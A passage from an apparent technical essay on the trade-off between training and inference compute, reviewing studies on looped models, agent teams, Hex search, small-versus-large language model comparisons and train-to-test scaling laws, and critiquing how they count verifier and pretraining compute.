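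Tillman believes that o1 and R1 could not extrapolate, and that labs began to master extrapolation only in the year before his essay, perhaps only in some domains. He expects the highest ceilings in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can easily recognise partial progress, and he thinks there may be no ceiling in many cases.

Several results fit his account. R1-Zero's accuracy jumped during training when DeepSeek raised the cap on its attempts, which suggests that the earlier cap had limited it. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, solving harder tasks more reliably. METR also sees reason to believe that new models can reach scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any expense.

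But none of this shows that the newer models are extrapolating. Laboratories may simply have trained them on longer tasks, which would raise N along with the useful budget. Telling the difference requires knowing how much compute each training task used, which Tillman acknowledges outsiders generally don't know. MIRI analysed published scores and found that performance levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every release period it examined, which is consistent with either limited extrapolation or none. Tillman's distinction is useful, but the date he gives for the change remains a hypothesis.

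Rising token use is weak evidence for a different reason. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a longer task takes more work, whether a person or a model does it. A new model that uses ten times the tokens on a task ten times as long may be no less efficient than the old one. To measure the return on extra reasoning, evaluators should give a model more compute on the same task.

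### Looped models

A chain of thought adds computation by adding tokens. A looped model adds it within each token, by passing the token through the same block of layers several times. The first few layers run once, the shared block runs r times, and the last few layers run once. The computation for each token is then

inference compute ≈ 2 × (parameters used once + r × parameters in the loop)

The hardware stores the shared block only once, so looping adds depth without adding parameters. It also lets the model do more steps of computation before it writes anything. Each loop passes its full internal values to the next, whereas a written token records only the word or part of a word the model chose.

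Looping, which means running the same layers more than once, improves a model without adding parameters. *CHASE* (2026) reports that looped versions of two designs predicted text better than ordinary models with the same number of stored layers. But each loop takes as much compute as a new set of layers would, so a developer could use the same compute to run an ordinary model with more layers.

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, compared the two at equal compute. They trained 116 models, each of which passed every token through 20 layers in total. The ordinary models had 20 different layers, while the looped models had fewer layers and repeated some of them. At the same width, all the models used about the same compute per token. The researchers then compared the best loss that each design could reach with the same training compute:

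| Times the block runs | Parameters compared with an ordinary model of equal width | Extra loss at equal training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61% | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| 4 | 41% | 0.05 to 0.08 |
| 8 | 31% | 0.09 to 0.12 |

Looped models did worse than ordinary ones at every compute budget. To measure the benefit of looping, the team changed the size term in the Chinchilla formula, multiplying the parameters in the loop by r^0.46, where r is the number of loops. An exponent of 1 would mean that a repeated layer is as good as a new one, and 0 would mean that repetition adds nothing. With four loops, the shared block is worth 4^0.46, or about 1.9, ordinary blocks but takes the compute of four. A looped model with 410 million parameters therefore matches an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion.

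These models are small, with training budgets of up to 2.15 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The researchers also trained one looped model and one ordinary model with about 20 times that compute, and the gap of 0.061 was within the range they had measured for four loops. The gap narrowed when they used several parallel channels to carry information between loops. The exponent rose to 0.65, and the model with two loops matched or beat the ordinary one at some budgets. They did not give the ordinary model the same improvement, so part of that gain may not be specific to looping.

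Looping can also be combined with mixture of experts. In *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026), looped models with experts improved slightly faster with compute than ordinary dense models. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, they averaged 37.1 on a set of benchmarks, against 36.9 for the dense models, with 12% fewer parameters. But mixture-of-experts models without loops did even better, so looping still lowered performance, though adding experts made up for the loss.

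Loss may understate how much looping helps reasoning. Schwethelm and colleagues cite earlier comparisons at equal compute in which looped models had higher loss and less factual knowledge than ordinary models, yet matched or beat them on reasoning benchmarks. In their own experiments, looped and ordinary models showed no consistent difference on mathematical word problems or simple reasoning tasks. For now, looping is most clearly useful when memory is limited but compute is plentiful.

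### Teams of agents

In a typical team, one agent divides a task into parts, others work on the parts, and one of them combines the results. Each agent starts with its own context, so it can work on its part without being distracted by context built up in the others. A separate agent can also check a piece of work without having read the reasoning that produced it. But if all the agents are copies of one model, they are likely to share its blind spots, as repeated attempts by a single model do.

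Dividing the work among agents can save some compute because attention takes more compute per token as the context grows. Suppose a model with Apertus 70B's dimensions writes 100,000 tokens in one run. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, attention adds an average of about 47% to the basic compute for each token. If ten agents write 10,000 tokens each, attention adds only about 5%. The single run takes 1.4 times as much compute as the ten short runs combined.

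Communication can easily use up that saving. If each of the ten agents first reads a shared brief of 5,000 tokens, the team processes 50,000 extra tokens, and its total exceeds that of the single run. Reading a token takes about as many operations as writing one. A fair comparison therefore counts every token the team reads or writes, and allows a single agent the same total.

McFadyen and colleagues held the total number of tokens fixed and compared one long run with several shorter, independent ones. Splitting the tokens across runs worked best on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, a set of medical questions, both of which the models answered without tools. It worked least well on the software and mathematics tasks, in which a model builds up files and test results as it goes, probably because every new run has to start from nothing.

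The independent runs shared no information, so the experiment measures the value of dividing a budget but not of cooperation. A team that shares its files would not have to start each part from nothing, but it would use some of its budget reading them.

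## Experiments that compare training and inference at equal compute

Holding the number of tokens fixed is a fair way to compare two methods of running the same model. A comparison between a small model and a large one must also count the training compute and the extra compute the large model uses per token. The first clean measurement of this kind used a board game.

### Training and search in Hex

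Jones (2021) studied Hex in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones's computer players used AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns a game by playing against itself. Before each move, the program builds a tree of possible continuations, and a neural network judges the positions in it. The network plays better with this search than without it, so it can improve by learning from the games played with search.

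Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. Jones then ran about 700 million matches to rate the snapshots on the Elo scale from chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. While players were still improving, ten times the training compute added about 500 points. A player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of their games.

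During training, the search tree always had 64 nodes, each a position for the network to evaluate. To measure how training compute trades off against test-time compute, Jones had snapshots of the networks play on the largest board with trees of 1 to 512 nodes. Weak and strong networks both got the full range, so the better-trained players could use extra test-time compute too. For the same playing strength, each tenfold increase in training compute cut the test-time compute needed by a factor of about 15, until the tree was down to a single node.

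Jones was surprised that one kind of compute could replace the other so easily, because test-time compute had seemed much cheaper. Jones's explanation was that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's play in all of them.

Which route takes less compute overall depends on the exchange rate between training and test-time compute and on the starting ratio of the two. Suppose a developer cuts training compute tenfold and makes up for it with 15 times as much search. This saves 90% of the original training compute and adds 14 times the original test-time compute, so the total falls only if test-time compute started out below about 6% of training compute.

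Hex is also a favourable case for search. The program has the exact rules, so every position in its search tree could occur in a game. Every game ends with a clear winner, and neither player can lose because of missing information. Training and search are unusually close substitutes in Hex because the network trains on games played with the help of search. A language model answering a legal question has none of these advantages.

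### Exchange rates in other domains

Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023) estimated rates for several techniques, mostly by fitting curves to published results. For Hex, it repeated and extended Jones's experiment. Converted from powers of ten, the largest useful trades were roughly these:

| Technique | Training compute | Inference compute at equal performance |
|---|---|---|
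| Tree search in Hex, weak players | 10 times less | 40 times more |
| Tree search in Hex, strong players | 40 times less | 13 times more |
| Many attempts at a programming problem, ten submissions allowed | 10 times less | 28 times more |
| Many attempts, unlimited submissions | 1,000 to 10,000 times less | 100,000 to 1 million times more |
| Smaller model trained on more text | 16 times more | 5 times less |
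| Pruning, which removes the least important parameters | 10 times more | 10 times less |

The two Hex rows show that the search needed to replace a tenfold increase in training falls with skill, from a 40-fold increase for a weak player to about fivefold for a strong one. Jones's figure of 15 lies between them. Larger networks alone could not reach perfect play, so search became more useful as play approached that level. At perfect play, training could no longer be traded for search, and a single combination of the two required the least compute.

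The fourth row depends on a reliable verifier that takes little compute. Even with one, the trade reduces total compute only for small numbers of questions. If a thousandfold reduction in training compute requires a millionfold increase in inference compute, the total falls only when inference originally used less than about a millionth of the compute used for training. For Apertus 70B, that is about 45,000 answers of 1,000 tokens. Epoch AI had little confidence in this row. It had extended the fitted curve over twice the range of the data, and on an easier mathematics benchmark extra attempts eventually stopped helping.

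Epoch AI expected a tenfold saving in training compute to require 10 to 100 times the inference compute for most language tasks that don't depend on specific facts. It made this judgement before reasoning models existed, and its survey found too little data on chains of thought to fit a curve. The 14-fold difference in tokens that MIRI found on science questions in 2026 falls within that range. But MIRI counted tokens rather than FLOP, and had to rely on estimates of training compute for most of the closed models.

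### A small language model against one 14 times larger

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment with language models, reported in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. They tested PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. To measure difficulty, they had the model attempt each problem 2,048 times and used its success rate to sort the problems into five equal groups, from level 1 (easiest) to level 5 (hardest).

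They tested two ways of using extra compute. One was search, guided by a verifier that scores each step of a solution. To train the verifier without human labels, they had PaLM 2-S* write many endings from each step of a sample solution, and used the share that reached the right answer as that step's target score. In beam search, the model writes several possible first steps, the verifier scores them, and the model writes several continuations of the most promising ones, repeating this until the solutions are complete. A simpler method, best-of-N, selects from complete solutions written independently.

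Beam search worked better on levels 3 and 4. On levels 1 and 2, its accuracy fell as the budget grew, because a more thorough search found more bad solutions that the verifier scored highly. Some of these solutions ended in pointless repeated steps, and others were only one or two steps long. Neither method made much progress on level 5.

The other method was revision. The team fine-tuned the model on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one, so that it learned to correct its own drafts. It then revised its answers in chains of up to 64 drafts. Because the model turned about 38% of its right answers back into wrong ones, the system chose among all the drafts by a vote or with a verifier. One long chain worked best on easy problems, and a mixture of revisions and new attempts worked best on harder ones.

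No single method was best at every difficulty level, so Snell and colleagues chose one for each level. This approach matched or nearly matched the results of independent sampling while using as little as a quarter of the compute. They then compared the smaller model using this approach with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters and answered each problem once, always choosing the most probable next token.

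### How much extra inference the small model gets

To make the totals equal, the small model has to use up everything the large one spent on its extra size. Let the small model have N parameters and D pretraining tokens, and let I be the number of tokens that either model generates over its lifetime by answering every question once. A model M times as large, trained on the same text, takes M times as much compute for both training and inference. If k is the factor by which the small model's inference can grow, then

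6ND + k × 2NI = M × (6ND + 2NI)

Dividing by 2NI and writing R for I/D, the ratio of inference tokens to pretraining tokens, gives

k = M + 3(M − 1)/R

The first term comes from the small model's cheaper tokens. The second term is the compute saved on training, shared out over all the questions. It is very large when there are few questions and almost vanishes when there are many. Snell and colleagues compared the models at three values of R, which for M = 14 give:

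| R | Share of the large model's compute used in training | Growth in the small model's inference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 95% | 258 times |
| 0.79 | 79% | 63 times |
| 22 | 12% | 16 times |

For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, such as Apertus, R = 22 means 330 trillion inference tokens. That is about eight days of Google's traffic at the rate it reported in October 2025. R = 0.16 would be more typical of a research model or one that a laboratory uses internally.

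With a low R, the small model generally did better on levels 1 to 3 and sometimes on level 4, while the large model did better on the hardest problems. As R rose, test-time compute kept its advantage on easy problems, but the larger model became the better choice on harder ones. Snell and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of compute are not interchangeable one for one. Test-time compute can replace pretraining on problems within the small model's reach, but it helps little on the rest.

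### What the comparison left out

The large model was given no extra test-time compute, although at low R this would have added little to its total. When training takes 95% of the large model's compute, making four attempts at each problem instead of one raises the total by only about 15%. The first few attempts usually improve results the most, so a large model given four attempts might have won on more difficulty levels.

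The team also held the training data fixed, so the rival put all its extra training compute into parameters. By the Chinchilla formula, a developer with 14 times the compute would do better with about 3.7 times the parameters and 3.7 times the text. Such a model would also be cheaper to run. The equation is easy to extend to this case. If the rival takes T times as much compute to train and m times as much per token,

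k = m + 3(T − 1)/R

With T = 14 and m = 3.7, the small model's allowance barely changes at R = 0.16, but at R = 22 it drops from 16 times to about 5.5 times.

The comparison also omits the compute used to judge each problem's difficulty. This took 2,048 attempts per problem, eight times the largest search budget in the experiment (256), even when a verifier estimated difficulty without the answer key. The team acknowledged this compute but left it out for simplicity. The budgets counted generated answers but not the compute the verifier used to score them. FLOP counts also exclude moving data in and out of memory, which is the basis of some later criticism.

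The small model also benefited from fine-tuning on the same kind of problem, both for revising answers and for verifying them. The researchers fine-tuned because ordinary models were poor at both tasks in 2024, and they expected later models to need it less. They chose MATH because they expected test-time compute to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs. The result covers only this one favourable subject and one family of models. Roberts and colleagues have since included both training and inference compute in a scaling law for choosing a model's size.

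### More attempts for both sizes

*Inference Scaling Laws* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) let models of every size make many attempts at each problem. It compared Pythia models on school mathematics problems, and the 7-billion and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, a mathematics model, on both school and competition problems. With little inference compute, many attempts by a small model beat a few by a large one. As compute increased, the small model's accuracy levelled off and the large model overtook it. On competition problems, Llemma 7B stayed ahead until it had made 128 attempts, which take as much compute as about 26 by Llemma 34B.

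For the Pythia models, the team fitted a line to the best model size N at each inference budget C:

log₁₀ C = 1.19 × log₁₀ N + 2.03

By this formula, the best model for ten times the budget is 6.9 times as large, which leaves enough compute for only about 1.4 times as many tokens. Small models did better at small budgets, but most of any increase was better spent on a larger model, even when both sizes could make more attempts. The comparison ignores training compute. Including it would favour small models, especially when there are few questions.

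Wu and colleagues also introduced a tree search called REBASE. After each step, a verifier scores the partial solutions, and the search gives the higher-scoring ones more continuations. For example, at one possible setting, it would split 32 continuations among partial solutions that score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 by giving them 21, 8 and 3. Lower-scoring solutions can still get some continuations, so the search can continue a good solution that the verifier underrated, which a search that keeps only the best few might discard.

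The same 34-billion-parameter verifier scored the solutions of both models, and the published FLOP appear to leave it out. They come to about 280 tokens per solution at the solver's own size, with nothing left over for scoring. If the verifier reads every token once, it uses as much compute as Llemma 34B does to write them and nearly five times as much as Llemma 7B. Adding that cost changes the comparison:

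| System | Accuracy on competition problems | FLOP as published | FLOP with the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 256 independent solutions | 45.5% | 10.0 × 10¹⁴ | 59 × 10¹⁴ |
| 34B, 64 independent solutions | 46.7% | 12.1 × 10¹⁴ | 24 × 10¹⁴ |
| 7B, 32 solutions by REBASE | 46.8% | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 9 × 10¹⁴ |
| 34B, 32 solutions by REBASE | 49.2% | 7.1 × 10¹⁴ | 14 × 10¹⁴ |

With independent solutions, the small model now does slightly worse than the large one while using more than twice the compute. With REBASE, it still matches the large model's independent solutions using much less compute. This correction doesn't affect simple majority voting, which needs no verifier.

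### A 1B model against a 405B model

A much larger gap in size appears in the title of Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*. They gave small models up to 512 attempts or search paths per problem, chose the best method for each, and compared them with larger models that answered once with a chain of thought:

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, budget of 512 | 72.2% | 10.0% |
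| Llama 3.2 3B, with search | 75.6% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, one answer | 71.4% | 23.3% |

The 1B model beat the 405B model on MATH-500 by less than a point, but scored less than half as much on the harder AIME. The 3B model beat the 405B model on both, though its lead on the AIME was only two problems out of 30. The 1B model scored 16.7% on the AIME with a smaller budget, which also differs by two problems from its score with the larger budget and shows how noisy the test is.

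The 405B model would probably have improved with the same extra test-time compute. Liu and colleagues gave extra compute to Qwen2.5 models of many sizes, and even the 72B model rose from 83.8% to 91.8% on MATH-500. The 7B, 14B and 32B models all reached about 91%. The extra compute nearly erased the accuracy gap between these sizes on this benchmark, partly because the larger models had little room left to improve.

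The team's compute figures also favor the small models, because the inference figure for the 3B model again seems to cover only the solver. That figure is 3.07 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, compared with 4.25 × 10¹⁷ for the 405B model. If the smallest verifier in the study, with 1.5 billion parameters, reads each token once, the 3B system uses slightly more inference compute than the 405B model. With a 7-billion-parameter verifier, it would use more than twice as much as the 405B model. Some of the small models' best results depended on a large verifier. Qwen2.5 7B scored 91.0% on MATH-500 with a 72-billion-parameter verifier and 88.0% with a 7-billion-parameter one. Pretraining the 3B model still took less than a two-hundredth of the compute used to pretrain the 405B model.

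Another comparison reverses after correction. Liu and colleagues reported that a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat R1 on the AIME, 83.3% to 79.8%, with a fifth of the inference compute. But they counted all of R1's 671 billion parameters, although only 37 billion are active for each token. When only active parameters are counted, the 7B model used nearly four times as much inference compute as R1, even without counting the verifier. The 7B model had also learned from 800,000 of R1's worked answers, so its ability depended partly on R1's training.

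### Comparisons with reasoning models

These experiments mostly gave extra compute to models that wrote short solutions. Later researchers have asked whether long reasoning is a better use of compute than a larger model that answers directly.

In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled test in which one teacher model answered the same prompts twice, once with its reasoning switched on and once with it off. They then trained two versions of each Qwen2.5 base model from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, one on each set of answers, so every size had a version that reasoned at length.

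Reasoning models usually scored higher than direct models of the same size. On open-ended mathematics, the 3B reasoning model scored 55.4%, more than the 14B direct model's 53.6%. But the reasoning models' outputs were 7 to 15 times as long. A 3B model that writes seven times as much text uses 3 × 7 = 21 units of compute for an answer that takes a 14B direct model 14 units. At equal inference compute, direct models were at or near the best accuracy in most cases. Reasoning was worth the extra compute only on open-ended questions, and only for models with at least 7 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions about programming, a 3B reasoning model used ten times as much inference compute as a 7B direct model to reach a similar score.

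Some of the wasted compute went to wrong answers, which were 1.5 to 2 times as long as right ones and more common with small models. Cutting off long answers did not help, because it lowered accuracy as well as compute.

The direct models looked even better on training compute, but that count must leave out pretraining. Boizard and colleagues report that a 7B direct model used a fifth as much training compute as a 3B reasoning model, which would be impossible if the count included the trillions of tokens used to pretrain each base model. Leaving out pretraining is reasonable for a developer who can download base models of any size, but for one who has to train them, it omits much of the compute the larger model requires.

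*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared 19 open models that each answered once with a full chain of thought. Accuracy rose with inference compute up to a point, which was lower for easier mathematics. More compute did not help a model solve problems beyond its ability.

MIRI's 2026 analysis includes two OpenAI models that could both reason for longer, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model took nine times as much compute to train and scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks, its score rose about five times as steeply with extra reasoning as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more from extra reasoning.

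Both are mixture-of-experts models, with 5.1 and 3.6 billion active parameters, so the larger one takes only 1.4 times as much compute per token. With T = 9 and m = 1.4 in the extended equation, the smaller model's inference can grow about 150 times at R = 0.16 but only 2.5 times at R = 22. Under heavy use, a small model's main advantage is its lower compute per token, and the mixture-of-experts design removes most of that advantage here.

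The newest test uses prices in place of FLOP. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, gave five low-cost reasoning models up to four times their usual token allowance and compared them with Claude Opus 5.5 answering once. Anthropic's model could reason before answering but had no extra attempts. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the strongest of the five (average cost per task in brackets):

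| Tasks | Flash, one answer | Flash, best result with extra compute | Claude Opus 5.5, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 76.7% ($0.05) | 86.7% ($0.18) | 95.0% ($0.10) |
| Programming contests | 99.0% ($0.01) | 99.0% ($0.03) | 93.0% ($0.03) |
| Multi-step work in apps | 48.7% ($0.02) | 51.2% ($0.02) | 92.5% ($0.10) |
| Command-line tasks | 10.0% ($0.31) | 10.0% ($0.36) | 43.3% ($1.93) |

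In mathematics, extra compute closed more than half the gap between Flash and Opus, but it made Flash, normally the cheaper model, more expensive than Opus. In programming, Flash was already ahead without extra compute. On the two kinds of agent tasks, extra compute barely helped. An agent's actions change its surroundings, so the system couldn't simply discard a bad attempt and had to compare plans before acting on one.

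Some of the poor results came from the software around the models. On programming, having a model choose among three of its own programs lowered accuracy by an average of 8.6 points across the five models. The selection step often returned no usable choice. When Yang and colleagues reran the selection on the saved programs and used the first program whenever this step failed, the loss became a gain of 3.6 points. They ran each task only once, and the final gap between Flash and Opus in mathematics is only five problems out of 60.

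### Where the experiments agree and conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from what each comparison allowed and counted:

| Comparison | Could the stronger model use extra test-time compute? | Training compute counted | Verifier's compute counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex players | Yes | All | No separate verifier |
| PaLM 2-S* and a model 14 times larger | No | Pretraining | No |
| Llemma 7B and 34B | Yes | None | No |
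| Llama 3B and 405B | No | Pretraining | No |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 14B | Yes, through longer reasoning | Fine-tuning only | No verifier |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 | Only within one answer | Only as far as prices reflect it | Yes |

None of the language-model experiments counts all the compute while also letting both models use extra test-time compute. Leaving out pretraining compute makes the small model look worse, while leaving out the verifier's compute or limiting the large model to one answer makes the small model look better. The claim that a small model can beat one over a hundred times its size depends on both ignoring the verifier's compute and limiting the large model to one answer. The finding that direct answers from a larger model beat long reasoning at equal training compute depends on ignoring pretraining compute.

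The experiments agree more closely on the effect of problem difficulty. Extra test-time compute made up for a smaller model's size on problems that the model could already solve some of the time. It failed to do so on the hardest level of MATH, on the AIME for the 1B model, and on agent tasks for Flash. Hex is an apparent exception, because search was worth most to the strongest players. It differs from the language tasks in that a player can always reach a better move by searching further, and the rules guarantee that the move is legal and the result certain, while a language model that almost never writes a correct proof has no such guarantee.

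Experiments conflict over which model size gains more from extra test-time compute. Small models gained far more on MATH-500, where Llama 3.2 1B rose by 40 points and Qwen2.5 72B by 8. Between the two gpt-oss models, the larger one gained more on the harder benchmarks. Both results are possible if accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as test-time compute grows. The small model is on the steep part of its curve on an easy benchmark, where the large one is already near the top, but it is still near the bottom on a hard benchmark, where the large one is on the steep part.

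## Choosing model size when the inference budget is known

Those experiments took finished models and asked how best to run them. A developer that has yet to train its model can also choose the size to suit the work ahead. For that, the lifetime formula needs one more factor, the number of attempts k that the system makes at each question:

lifetime compute ≈ 6ND + 2NTQk

Q is still the number of questions and T the number of tokens in each attempt.

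### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants a model as good as Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla's loss is 1.974 under the corrected loss formula, and a smaller model can reach the same loss by training on more text. The table compares three such models on a billion questions, with 1,000 tokens per attempt. Compute is in units of 10²³ FLOP.

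| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Lifetime total, 1 attempt | Lifetime total, 10 attempts | Lifetime total, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 | 7.3 | 19.9 | 146 |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 7.7 | 8.4 | 14.7 | 78 |
| 20 billion | 16.2 trillion | 19.5 | 19.9 | 23.5 | 59 |

The largest of the three models takes the least total compute with one attempt per question. The 35-billion-parameter model takes the least with ten attempts, and the smallest takes the least with 100, even though training it takes more than three times as much compute as training the largest. Multiplying the number of questions by ten has the same effect on the totals as multiplying the number of attempts by ten, because T, Q and k affect the totals only through their product.

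As the model shrinks, each further cut requires a larger increase in training text. Halving the model from 70 billion to 35 billion parameters takes 2.6 times as much text, and the smaller cut from 35 billion to 20 billion multiplies that amount by another 4.4. A 15-billion-parameter model would need about 76 trillion tokens. Below about 10.7 billion parameters, no amount of text is enough, because the size term alone exceeds the target.

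The example gives every model the same T, which would bias the comparison against larger models if they reasoned more briefly. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the largest with 70 billion parameters, on more than 4,000 problems and found that output length depended only weakly on model size.

### The first law to include demand

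In 2023, Sardana and Frankle published the first scaling law to include inference demand. Sardana, Portes and colleagues expanded it in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024). Hoffmann and colleagues had looked for the lowest loss at a fixed training compute, whereas Sardana and Frankle fixed the loss and looked for the model size and training length that minimise the total compute for training and inference. They solved the problem numerically because it has no simple algebraic solution.

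If a model will process far fewer tokens in use than in training, the best size is close to what Chinchilla's scaling law recommends. As expected use grows, the best size gets smaller. To match the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model when demand is 10 trillion tokens, Sardana and colleagues recommend training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text, which saves 28% of the lifetime compute. They used Hoffmann's published constants, which overestimate how much text the larger model needs. With the corrected constants and a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 600 billion tokens, the same reduction in size requires 3.1 times as much text and saves about 40%.

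This advice can lead to hundreds or thousands of training tokens per parameter, while the Chinchilla experiments mostly stayed below 100. To test whether such long training still helps, the team trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. The loss was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and at up to 1,000 for the larger models the team had the budget to train that long. But it fell more slowly than a formula fitted to shorter runs predicts. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) also found overtrained models essential for fitting such a scaling law. The 16.2 trillion tokens in the example above are therefore probably too few.

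A developer also has to choose the model size before it knows the demand. In the example, if it trains the 20-billion-parameter model expecting 100 attempts per question but needs only one, it uses 2.7 times as much compute as the best choice for that demand. If it trains the 70-billion-parameter model and then needs 100 attempts, it uses 2.5 times as much. The 35-billion-parameter model never uses more than about 31% more compute than the best of the three, so a middle size is a reasonable hedge.

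The law's main limit is that each question gets one answer, so it leaves out the benefit of repeated attempts.

### Train-to-test scaling laws

Roberts and colleagues added that benefit in April 2026 with what they call train-to-test, or T², scaling laws. These choose the model's size, its training tokens and the number of attempts together, under two limits:

6ND ≤ training budget, and 2Nk ≤ inference budget

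The inference budget is the compute available for each token position in an answer. A budget of 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP allows one attempt by a 70-billion-parameter model or 200 attempts by a 350-million-parameter model.

The team built two models of performance. One adds a term for attempts to the Chinchilla formula:

L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b + G/k^g

Here L is the average negative logarithm of pass@k on a task, and G and g are fitted constants. When the whole inference budget is spent, k equals the budget divided by 2N, so the last term grows with model size. Chinchilla's formula has no term that does this, so its best model is larger. The weakness of this formula is that extra attempts lower L by the same amount for a poor model as for a good one.

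The other model predicts pass@k directly. To allow for differences in difficulty, it describes the success rates on a task's questions by a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. The pretraining-style loss formula sets the curve's mean and spread. If a and b are now the two parameters of that curve and B is the beta function, then

pass@k = 1 − B(a, b + k)/B(a, b)

With a = 0.2 and b = 1.8, for example, the average success rate is 10%, but most questions are much harder than average and a few are easy. Ten attempts per question solve 34% of the questions. If every question had a success rate of 10%, ten attempts would solve 65%.

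To fit both scaling laws, Roberts and colleagues used 85 small language models from an earlier study and added 21 heavily overtrained ones of their own. The models have 5 million to 901 million parameters and were trained on about 50 million to 120 billion tokens. To test the laws, they fitted them to the 85 older models alone and predicted the performance of the other 21. The average error was 2.8% for the loss-based law and 8.4% for the accuracy-based law, and both somewhat overestimated performance.

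### How far the optimum moves

Both laws recommend far smaller models trained on far more text per parameter than Chinchilla's 20 tokens, and the accuracy-based law goes further. In Snorkel AI's *Train-to-Test (T²) Scaling Laws* (2026), the transcript of a talk, Roberts compares the forecast with LFM2.5-350M, which the company Liquid AI trained on 28 trillion tokens, or 80,000 per parameter. The model lies close to the predicted optimum. This is weak support, since a company might also want a model that small to fit on small devices. The ratio also can't extend to large models. At 80,000 tokens per parameter, all public text, by Epoch AI's estimate, would be enough to train a model of under 4 billion parameters.

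Under a fixed inference budget, following the Chinchilla scaling rule can make performance worse as training compute grows. Under that rule, more training compute means a larger model, which can make fewer attempts within the budget, and at some point having fewer attempts outweighs the better training.

The reason to overtrain is inference rather than reasoning itself. Shen and colleagues divided chess training budgets between pretraining and RL without counting inference, and the best number of pretraining tokens stayed close to Chinchilla's.

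Under the loss-based T² law, a larger inference budget shifts the optimum towards larger models, because many attempts make the last term small and bring the law closer to Chinchilla's formula. Roberts and colleagues found only modest changes across the budgets they tried. The worked example gives the opposite result because the developer had to pay for the extra attempts, whereas the T² laws treat a bigger budget as additional compute that is available to use.

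### What the tests covered

The direct test compared models that had taken equal compute to train, 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and gave them equal inference budgets. The number of attempts below follows from each model's size:

| Task | Best overtrained model | Chinchilla-optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 49.9% (37 million parameters, 27 attempts) | 27.3% (455 million, 2 attempts) |
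| Simple arithmetic in steps | 57.9% (37 million, 27 attempts) | 18.4% (901 million, 1 attempt) |
| Recall of simple facts | 14.6% (84 million, 12 attempts) | 5.8% (901 million, 1 attempt) |
| School science questions (SciQ) | 1.2% (37 million, 27 attempts) | 0.22% (611 million, 2 attempts) |
| Elementary science (ARC-Easy) | 0.14% (149 million, 7 attempts) | 0.07% (611 million, 2 attempts) |

The overtrained models also did better on the other three tasks: OpenBookQA (another science test), synthetic questions about everyday causes, and synthetic questions about where objects are. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 1,000 questions for each of the four synthetic tasks. In a typical question, the model completes a sentence about the capital of Egypt.

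The science scores are far below chance for four-option questions because the models were not shown the options. The researchers calculated pass@k from the probability each model gave to the exact wording of the right answer. This method effectively assumes a perfect verifier and leaves out chains of thought.

The margins may also overstate the benefit of overtraining. On five of the eight tasks, the Chinchilla-optimal model was the largest in the set, at 901 million parameters. By the 6ND rule, it had trained on only about five tokens per parameter. With the same training compute, a model at the usual ratio of 20 would have been half the size and could have made twice as many attempts within the same inference budget.

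Smaller models kept their advantage after further training on three of the tasks. After ordinary fine-tuning on SciQ, a model with 149 million parameters scored 56.1%, against 29.0% for one with 901 million. The gap was smaller, 66.8% to 57.6%, when the training loss included only errors on the answers. The predicted optimum moved part of the way back towards larger models, which fits earlier evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

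Neither kind of fine-tuning was RL, which often makes a model's answers less varied and so makes repeated attempts less useful. When a listener at the talk raised this, Roberts agreed that the laws don't cover it. He also said the team had chosen tasks with a single clear answer because success rates are hard to estimate when many solutions are valid.

For a mathematics or programming system, the direction of the result is more reliable than its magnitude, because the forecasts run to 10²⁵ FLOP, about 390,000 times the largest training budget in the data. A larger model can still be the better choice for very hard problems. A developer would need to refit the scaling law on its own tasks, with the verifier it plans to use.

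### How to divide one budget

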